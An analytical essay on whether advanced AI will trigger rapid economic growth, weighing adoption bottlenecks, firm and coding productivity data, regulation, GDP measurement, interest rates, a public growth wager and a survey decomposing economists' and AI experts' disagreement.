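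Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their view more than they have changed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

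With this condition, the framework is a weaker argument against an eventual takeoff than many of its readers assume. It describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but not superintelligent, and it makes no prediction about what comes after. Human-level AI would also remove several of the framework's speed limits. A system that matched professionals at their jobs would by definition be reliable, and it could learn an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a new employee does. Laws, norms and the structure of organisations would still take time to change.

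In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but society to transform only as fast as people and organisations change. They also think people can ease the bottlenecks. For example, if clinical trials limit how much AI can do for medicine, they want to know whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. If such reforms succeeded, the lags would be shorter than in the past.

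### What firms and programmers report

Surveys of how many firms use AI disagree widely, partly because their questions and respondents differ. Sadun's *Management and Reskilling in the Age of GenAI* cites a US Census figure from September 2025 showing that only 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. A paid internet survey by McKinsey found that 88 percent of organisations used it in at least one part of the business.

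*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) probably provides the best figures. It reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives at representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 69 percent of firms, but 89 percent of executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

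The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Executives in these surveys have predicted their own sales fairly well a year ahead, so their answers deserve some weight. But AI improved a great deal in the year after they answered, and few of them can have planned for that. Boris Vujčić, the European Central Bank's vice-president, gave a similar estimate in December 2026. He thinks rapid adoption could add up to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro-area productivity growth over ten years, according to Business AM's *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen* (2026).

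Programming should show larger effects, since AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted it early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is a striking result for an established company, and suggests that determined managers can speed up adoption a lot. However, developers told to double their output may split their work into smaller changes, so the firm's useful output may have less than doubled.

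The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied whether AI's effect on coding carried through to software releases and downloads. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

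Weak links can explain the gap between the first two numbers. If writing code were 36 percent of the work behind a release, and the rest took as long as before, writing code 2.8 times as fast would produce 30 percent more releases. Even instant coding would produce only 56 percent more. To go beyond that, developers would also have to speed up testing, design, and decisions about what to build. The downloads suggest that demand is another limit, since more software isn't worth much unless people want to use it.

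The two studies are compatible, since one counted code changes and the other also counted finished products. Together they suggest that people can adopt AI quickly in one part of a job while the final output rises much more slowly. Both describe AI that people supervise, so they can't show what would happen if AI handled a whole project, from the first idea through customer support.

### Rules and safety decisions

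Some delays come from rules. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

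These stages depend on the number of patients rather than the amount of time, so a busy service could pass through them quickly. Doctors' time would soon stop limiting how many patients the service could treat. Repeating the process for riskier drugs and in other states will be slower. If every condition needs its own pilot, medicine could take decades to make full use of AI that already works. But regulators who trusted the early results might approve AI for many conditions at once.

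Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips across the country, for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

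Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of people blocking a technology that is safer than human drivers. The freeway ban is a more complicated case, because a car that is safe on average may still be unable to handle an unusual road closure. Even a car that drives better than people on most trips may have to wait for permission to make all of those trips. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, and seventeen years later its cars still carry only a tiny share of American passengers.

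AI companies also hold back their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. It released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay of about two months was trivial compared with the decades that electrification took.

Future delays may be longer. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some believe the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. If companies can't make their best models safe, human-level AI could exist for years without most firms being able to use it. But rivals have usually caught up within months, so a long delay would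 require many developers to agree to it or a government to enforce it.

### Could AI spread much faster?

People who expect rapid growth can reasonably argue that AI is easier to adopt than electricity was. Factories had to buy motors and put up buildings to benefit from electricity, whereas anyone with a phone or a computer can use AI, and more than a billion people do. ARI (2025) argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies in its pace and its "plasticity", and therefore needs its own category.

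Evidence on early adopters partly supports this claim. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports surveys from late 2024 in which 45 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Adoption at work had been faster than for the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. But the deep use that raises output was still rare. People used AI in only 1 to 7 percent of all working hours, and the time they saved equaled 1.4 percent of all working hours.

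Spending by customers is a better sign of deep use, and it has grown very fast. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post, puts revenue growth in 2025 at 200 to 300 percent for OpenAI and around 800 percent for Anthropic, which then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. Companies rarely grow even 100 percent a year once they earn billions. Firms wouldn't keep increasing their spending this much unless they expected a return. Still, $300 billion of revenue would be only 1 percent of US output, so the industry can grow at record speed for some time before it changes the economy much.

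The most important part of the reply is that AI could do the work of adopting AI. An AI agent may be able to connect old databases, rewrite a company's procedures and train its staff, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. If the agent worked as a "drop-in remote worker", Tawil's (2026) term in *The AI Labor Debate*, a firm could take it on like a new employee, without redesigning anything. The comparison with adding new workers to the economy, which Moll and Imas reject, fits human-level AI much better than the AI that firms have now.

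Current agents appear to have some of the abilities needed to put AI to use in a company. Tawil reports that expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's in 83 percent of comparisons, on tasks that took people seven hours on average. But those tasks came with clear instructions, unlike reorganising a company. Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Adopting AI is also open-ended, because someone has to work out what the problem is and persuade colleagues to change.

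Competition could speed up adoption where managers hesitate. Top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so a new firm built around AI could undercut them and still make good profits. Electrification took four decades even though factories faced competition, but a new competitor then had to build a plant. In law or accounting, it needs little more than customers and computing power. AI could spread this way even if established firms never reorganised, because newcomers could take their business.

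Tawil cites a Stanford study that may show that firms are already responding to AI. After the release of ChatGPT, employment fell by 16 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. Economists dispute how much of this decline AI caused. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found signs that the American job market had started to change faster even before AI agents were widely used, though they thought it was too early to judge AI's full effects.

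Competition is much weaker in hospitals, schools and government, where customers can't easily leave and licences keep newcomers out. It also can't speed up adoption where the law requires a human, or where power lines and robots have to be built first. Human-level AI would therefore probably transform much office work within a few years but take decades to transform other sectors.

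## Would a takeoff show in GDP and market prices, and has one begun?

Even if AI transformed most office work within a few years, the change could take a while to appear in national statistics. American companies are building data centres quickly, but there is little sign so far that using AI has raised growth across the economy.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP values goods and services at the prices people pay, so a free chatbot adds nothing to it directly. Suppose a woman used to pay $300 for help with her tax return and now gets the same help from a free chatbot. She is better off, but GDP is $300 lower until she spends the money on something else.

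Cheaper and better services cause a similar problem. To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index. This works badly for legal advice, which, unlike eggs, has no standard unit. If AI lets a law firm charge half as much for the same contracts and the price index misses the change, the firm's measured output halves. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), lists such price declines among the reasons AI's effects are hard to measure. It also points out that many firms buy AI as an input. A bank's subscription to a model is a cost to the bank, so the benefit appears in GDP only through the bank's own services, where few people would credit AI.

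These gaps could make a slow takeoff harder to see in GDP. If unpaid use of AI were worth $1,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults, GDP would omit $270 billion, or a little under 1 percent. If that value built up over three years, official figures would understate annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points, roughly a third of the extra percentage point of growth that the median economist expects in the rapid scenario.

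But measurement error couldn't hide explosive growth. Suppose US output really grew by 20 percent a year for five years while the official figure was 2.5 percent. By the end, statisticians would be missing about $40 trillion of goods and services a year, more than the whole US economy produces now.

GDP is least informative about what happens inside AI laboratories. Statisticians count a company's research as investment and generally value it at what the company spent. A laboratory that spends $1 billion and builds a superhuman AI researcher therefore adds as much to GDP that year as one that spends $1 billion and finds nothing. The difference appears in GDP only when someone sells the results or uses them to produce something else.

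### A late indicator

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known case against relying on GDP in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He was mainly concerned with danger, and argued that people could lose most of their ability to change how AI turns out before growth accelerates. For example, an AI system that was very good at hacking or designing weapons could shift the balance of power while adding almost nothing to output.

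This is a good argument against waiting for GDP before taking AI seriously, but a much weaker one against using GDP to test forecasts of an economic takeoff, since such a takeoff means faster growth in output. GDP also covers every sector, and statisticians can check it by adding up incomes as well as spending. They can't check a list of impressive AI capabilities this way, and such a list doesn't show whether the rest of the economy has kept up.

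For an earlier warning, Soto and colleagues suggest watching AI's capabilities and costs first, then investment and adoption, and finally productivity and jobs, because past general-purpose technologies affected the economy in roughly that order. They describe the United States in July 2026 as being in a "buildout phase", with capabilities, investment and adoption all rising but effects on jobs confined to a few groups.

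### Growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. GDP rose just over 1 percent during the quarter, which would amount to 4.3 percent if the pace lasted a full year. Total income, the other way of measuring GDP, grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent, so the strong quarter probably wasn't a statistical accident.

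A single quarter is still very weak evidence of a takeoff. The first estimate, published a month earlier, was 3.4 percent, and the revision was almost as large as the percentage point that economists expect the rapid scenario to add. Growth also swings widely from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

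In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton writes that growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947 and that the first estimate for the third quarter, 3.4 percent, was higher than growth in each of the previous three quarters. Based on all four quarterly figures, growth over the latest four quarters averaged about 2.5 percent at most, which is what the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected for 2025–29 without assuming any particular AI scenario.

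In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (2026), John Williams, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges for policymakers. A rough calculation shows why. If quarterly growth rates typically land about 2 points above or below their trend, economists would need about four years of data to distinguish a one-point rise in the trend from chance. A ten-point rise would stand out within a quarter or two. The 2026 figures are therefore good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but economists can't tell from them whether a slow takeoff has just started.

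Productivity figures are more useful in one respect, since working more hours doesn't by itself raise output per hour. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve's chairman said that productivity growth had been fairly strong lately but had not risen permanently, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026). Even a lasting rise in productivity growth wouldn't prove that AI had improved how people work, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment.

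If AI were already driving productivity, the sectors that use it most should be pulling away from the others. Soto and colleagues compared sectors by their exposure to AI. Productivity seems to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady. They suspect that bottlenecks elsewhere in firms are offsetting the gains on single tasks, much as faster coding has led to only modestly more software releases.

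### Building data centres and using AI

The investment boom is visible in US GDP data. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first estimate, and investment in software at 9.6 percent. Housing investment fell. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that investment growth is almost entirely due to AI. Spending on buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and some businesses can't find construction workers.

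Much of this spending does not add to GDP, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase adds nothing. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that in the third quarter investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where people in the United States do more of the work.

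Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment reduced US GDP growth by about 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter. The newspaper concludes that AI investment is slowing the economy for now. This is misleading, because without the imported equipment, most of the investment that used it would not have happened either. Some buyers also imported early to avoid a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products due in December.

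Counting AI investment without subtracting imported equipment overstates its contribution to American output. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports an estimate that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That would be more than half of all growth in the period, but the estimate is a poor guide to the effect on American output unless it excludes imports. When Soto and colleagues tried to subtract imports for 2025 and early 2026, they found that AI-related investment had still added meaningfully to growth, though the net amount varied a lot between quarters.

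Technology companies' spending figures are also a rough guide to AI investment. Amazon consistently spends the most, but at the end of 2025 servers and networking gear made up only about a third of the value of its buildings and equipment. Much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries. On the other hand, companies increasingly lease data centres, and these don't appear in their capital spending.

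None of these figures measures the effect of *using* AI. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody later finds a valuable use for it. If companies kept building at the same high rate, construction would stop adding to growth, because growth depends on the increase in spending. Fast growth that continued after construction levelled off would be much better evidence of a takeoff than the growth of 2026.

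Rising computer prices fit badly with models of explosive growth, in which machines get cheaper or more productive as they multiply. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after a long period in which they usually fell. For now, demand for computing exceeds what factories can supply.

The labour economist Gad Levanon thinks a second boom will follow, as companies build products that use the new capacity, such as AI tutors, robots and driverless trucks. According to EconoTimes, he expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. That would be a clear improvement and would roughly match what the economists expected for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario.

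### What interest rates should do

Market prices might give an earlier signal than GDP because they depend on what investors expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is publicly known.

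People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Firms that expect very productive machines want to borrow to build them. Less saving and more borrowing both push real interest rates up. Fear of extinction has a similar effect, since people won't save for a future they don't expect to see. Real rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, so they concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI within about thirty years or the market was wrong.

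The standard formula is

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. The number ρ measures how much people prefer to have things now, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the real rate is 3 percent. If investors are certain that growth will be 2 percent for ten years and then 20 percent for the next twenty, average growth is 14 percent and a thirty-year bond should pay about 15 percent.

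However, few investors would be certain of that takeoff. The table shows what the same bond should pay if they see only some chance of it and otherwise expect growth to stay at 2 percent.

| Chance of a takeoff after ten years | Real interest rate on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is most valuable if its owner stays relatively poor, and investors still have to prepare for that possibility. So low rates are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they rule it out. They are even weaker evidence about a slow takeoff. If everyone were sure that growth would be one percentage point higher, as the economists expect in the rapid scenario, the real rate would rise by only one point. Yields on bonds that mature before a takeoff begins are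 less informative still.

### Objections, later studies and current rates

The most obvious objection is that investors may be wrong. A trader who thinks so could borrow at today's low rates and spend the money, or bet that long-term bond prices will fall. But the bet might take decades to pay off, and the winnings would be worthless if AI killed everyone. Markets can therefore take longer to correct mistakes about the distant future than mistakes about next year's profits.

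People might also save *more* if they expected a takeoff. A worker who thinks AI will take her job has good reason to save, even if the country is about to become much richer. Others might save for things that money can't buy yet, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. Both kinds of saving would hold interest rates down. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats the whole country as one person with one income.

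But saving in anticipation of AI needn't lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect their wealth at the time of automation to determine how much AI labour they control. In his main scenarios, competition for AI labour raises one-year interest rates to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it. If his model is roughly right, ordinary interest rates are stronger evidence that few people expect such a change soon.

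Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term bond yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or enormous abundance. The sample is small, and plenty of other news affects bonds over a few weeks. Still, one would expect yields to rise if each release had persuaded investors that a takeoff was near.

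Baker reports that the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. It had been a little above 4 percent, so it is now around 5 percent. Consumer prices excluding food and energy rose at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in the third quarter, according to BEA. If investors expect that inflation rate to continue, the real interest rate is about 2.5 percent, below even the 3 percent that the example gives for an economy with no takeoff. The formula is evidently a poor guide to the exact level of rates, so changes in rates are more informative.

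Chow, Halperin and Mazlish would predict a rise like this, but it has several ordinary explanations. Baker says most commentators attribute most of the rise to AI spending, though he is not sure he agrees. He suggests that investors may just expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep its own rates higher. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that inflation sped up in October and that many Federal Reserve officials supported further rate increases. Even if AI is responsible, the cause could be heavy borrowing to build data centres, which would push up rates whether or not households expected to become rich.

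### The fall in AI shares

Investors sold off technology shares in autumn 2026. But in late November the head of equity research at State Street, an investment company, said the company was buying them after the fall and found chip companies particularly attractive, according to EconoTimes.

Share prices can fall for reasons that have little to do with what AI will achieve, so the sell-off doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect less from it. In a simple textbook formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which dividends grow. If investors require 8 percent and dividends grow by 4 percent a year, the share is worth 25 times next year's dividend. If higher interest rates raise the required return to 9 percent, the share is worth 20 times the dividend, a fifth less, although nobody expects lower profits. A takeoff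 should itself raise interest rates, so investors could sell some shares because they expect one.

Even if investors sold because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off, the sell-off would be weak evidence against a takeoff. AI could make the economy far more productive while competition kept prices low and passed most of the gains to customers.

For the same reasons, the earlier rise in AI shares was weak evidence of a takeoff. A company's value can double because investors expect it to take a larger share of existing spending. Soto and colleagues note that markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, while figures for output and jobs have shown only limited signs of broad change. The fall in share prices narrowed that gap a little, but it can't show whether the markets or the economic figures were the more accurate guide to AI's effects.

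Baker thinks stock market gains have driven much of the recent growth in consumer spending, so a longer slump in share prices could slow the economy even if AI kept improving.

### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, included a slump of that kind among three scenarios he described in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In the first, productivity rises, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and growth stays above its long-run average with nearly full employment. In the second, growth is also faster, but automation replaces enough jobs to push up unemployment. In the third, AI disappoints after heavy investment, share prices fall, and the economy slows, then eventually recovers without the productivity gains investors had expected.

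Rugaber explains that an executive order requires federal agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence", so Warsh's use of the term need not be a prediction of machines far beyond human ability. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, reports that Warsh described the cases as "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that another outcome would probably prove more accurate. Growth of 4 percent would be enough for the first scenario, so the speech is not evidence that the Federal Reserve expects explosive growth.

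Warsh suggested that AI might matter more than electricity or the combustion engine because it could help produce new ideas. EconoTimes reports that he also cited estimates that American research effort has grown more than 20-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by even more. AI would therefore have to greatly increase research just to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

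According to Rugaber, Warsh had suggested in earlier speeches that AI could let the economy grow without more inflation, which might allow the Federal Reserve to lower interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument supports higher rates instead. If people come to expect much faster growth, the real interest rate that balances saving and investment rises. A central bank that held rates below that level would encourage people to spend the gains before the economy had produced them.

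The Federal Reserve has set up a task force on productivity and jobs to study these questions. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the task force's leaders as the investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, the economist who models weak links and now works at Anthropic. All three have ties to companies that gain from high expectations of AI.

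### Terms of the growth wager

A bet on growth avoids some of the problems of inferring expectations from interest rates and share prices. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against a 15 percent rise in US output per person within a year, at odds of four to one. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Will MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. They agreed the terms on X in August 2026.

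The fast-growth side wins the bet as soon as official figures show a quarter in which real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. If the government includes AI systems in the population, the bettors will still count only humans. Payments rise with inflation. Nobody has put money aside, so the bettors rely on one another's reputations. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity rather than him.

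Someone who expects explosive growth to make her richer would value the winnings from a bet on it less, so she might need to put its chance well above the break-even 20 percent before betting. If she expected to be twice as rich, and therefore valued a dollar half as much, she would have to put the chance above one in three. The same effect makes interest rates insensitive to small chances of a takeoff. It matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

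Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important, and its author sides with Moll. EconoTimes, summarising a November post by the economist Arnold Kling, also puts Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other. The August terms name neither man. Hanson's position would fit his old forecast that growth will explode only after a long wait for human-level machines.

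An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, allows more time and covers the whole world. Barnett wins if world output or energy consumption in any year before 2043 is more than 30 percent above its previous peak. Such a large rise in energy consumption would be hard to miss even if GDP had become a poor measure of what machines produce.

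## Do the experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Someone who forecasts growth of 30 percent a year and someone who forecasts 3 percent may expect different AI capabilities, or they may expect the same capabilities and disagree about how those would affect the economy. If they disagree about AI, each new model should bring their views closer together, but if they disagree about economics, AI could improve for years without changing either forecast.

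### Cunningham's comparison

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham collected economists' and AI insiders' published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a sceptic of explosive growth, reports that almost all the economists expected an effect of less than 3 percent a year, while the insiders expected much more, in some cases 30 percent.

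Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought people's views on how fast AI would spread, or how easily its output could replace human services, mattered much less than their views on how quickly AI would improve. The published forecasts partly support him. Acemoglu's low estimate and the models of explosive growth that Trammell and Korinek review use similar economic reasoning but are based on very different assumptions about AI.

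Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the two camps differ largely because economists think weak links seriously limit growth. But how much weak links limit growth depends both on how easily one task can replace another, which is a question about the economy, and on how many tasks machines will leave undone, which is partly a question about AI.

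Published forecasts can't show whether experts disagree about AI or about economics, because each forecaster chooses what kind of AI to assume. Nobody knows how much growth Acemoglu would predict if he assumed the same AI as Aschenbrenner. Karger and colleagues could make a better comparison because all their respondents forecast growth for the same written scenarios.

### Splitting up the variance

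Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. Imagine picking an economist at random, using her odds to draw one of the scenarios, and then drawing a growth rate from her forecast for that scenario. Doing this many times gives a wide spread of growth rates. Karger and colleagues calculated how much of the spread comes from each of four sources:

- each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
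- disagreement between forecasters about growth within the same scenario
- each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur
- disagreement between forecasters about how likely the scenarios are

If Cunningham is right, the last source should be larger than the second.

The calculation needs a full range of possible growth rates from each person, so Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each respondent's three forecasts: a central one, a low one (with a 10 percent chance of growth falling below it) and a high one (with a 10 percent chance of growth exceeding it). They had asked for low and high forecasts only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional case, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios and worked out the merged curve from the rapid and unconditional curves.

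They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of the rapid scenario | Growth if it occurs | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

These two disagree mainly about AI. The different odds they give the scenarios account for 11 percent of the variance, and their different growth forecasts within the scenarios account for 3 percent. The rest comes from each one's own uncertainty.

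The real respondents look very different. The table gives the percentage of the variance in growth forecasts that comes from each source.

| Source of variance | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2025–29 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 | 79.7 | 65.1 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 31.1 |
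| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario contributes roughly fifty times as much to the differences between their growth forecasts for 2025–29 as their disagreement about which scenario will occur. Both disagreements are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's low and high forecasts were 1.2 and 5.5 percent, while half of all central forecasts fell between 2.9 and 4.5 percent.

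Economists disagree about AI, despite the 0.3 percent figure. A quarter gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. The 0.3 percent figure is small because economists expect the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds about 0.13 points to expected growth. Even if half the economists were certain the rapid scenario would happen and the other half were certain it wouldn't, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that disagreement about AI would contribute less than disagreement about growth does now.

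A simpler comparison, without fitted curves, supports the same conclusion. Karger and colleagues split the economists by how likely they thought the rapid scenario was. For 2025–29, those who thought it less likely forecast growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario, and those who thought it more likely forecast 3.3 percent. For 2045–49, the first group forecast 3.3 percent and the second 4.0 percent. So economists who expect faster AI progress may also expect somewhat more growth from it in the long run, but the difference is small.

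Cunningham's conclusion therefore looks wrong for the people in this survey. It could still be right for the people he compared, since few survey respondents held views as bold as those of his AI insiders. But if different assumptions about AI explained most of the gap, economists who were told to assume very capable AI should have moved most of the way towards 30 percent, and they moved only to 3.5 percent.

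### What the scenarios left open

The decomposition only works if people who answer for the same scenario imagine the same AI. Each scenario bundled research, programming, creative work, management and robotics. Two economists could both accept the rapid scenario while one pictured excellent robots and the other pictured brilliant software and clumsy robots. Any difference in their growth forecasts would then count as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

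A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030 and leave the next two decades open. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whichever scenario came true. Another thought that AI would eventually hit a plateau, and that its state in 2030 had "very little bearing" on its state in 2050. For people who think this way, the choice of scenario can make little difference to growth in 2045–49. Their different expectations about AI after 2030 show up as disagreement about growth within a scenario, so the 19.4 percent in the table includes an unknown amount of disagreement about AI.

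Bayesian Investor, a blogger and one of the superforecasters who took part, makes this criticism in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). In a parallel survey, the blogger had forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would multiply output about 260-fold. The blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario, so the choice between them made little difference.

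Bayesian Investor also doubts that anyone forecasting more than ten years ahead can separate AI's abilities from the speed of its adoption. Sufficiently capable AI could start and run new companies, which wouldn't have to wait for old ones to reorganise. An economist who expects adoption to take 40 years because firms took that long to adopt electric motors is therefore making an assumption about AI's abilities, namely that people will have to install and manage it.

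Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides disagreement about which of the two is likelier, although a rough calculation suggests that this accounts for only 1 or 2 percent of the variance. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent a year to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the results. The cap treats forecasts of 10 and 30 percent much alike, so the results are a poor guide to disagreement about explosive growth.

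They also had to discard forecasts whose overall range was too narrow to fit the same person's forecasts for the rapid scenario. For 2025–29, this removed 7 percent of the economists' growth forecasts and 22 percent of the AI experts'. People who expect a big jump in growth in the rapid scenario but give a narrow overall range can fail this test, so it may have removed some of those who thought AI progress mattered most.

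### Anchors on the screen

Before giving their odds for the scenarios, respondents read that an earlier panel's average odds were 29.8 percent for the slow scenario, 47.9 percent for the moderate one and 22.3 percent for the rapid one. Some may have moved their odds towards these averages, which would have made the respondents' disagreement about AI look smaller than it was.

The growth questions came with a chart of past US growth. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too heavily (anchoring). Someone who sees 45 years of growth between roughly 0 and 5 percent may feel that 7 percent is a daring forecast. A future survey could measure this effect by hiding the chart from half the respondents. Until then, we can't tell how much of the 3.5 percent forecast reflects economic reasoning rather than the chart.

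Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey. Bayesian Investor notes that just 30 of the roughly 2,200 AI industry professionals on a list took part, and suspects that those who saw the greatest effects from AI were too busy to answer. The bias could also run the other way, because people who find AI's economic effects important have more reason to spend eight hours forecasting them.

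### Do the forecasts add up?

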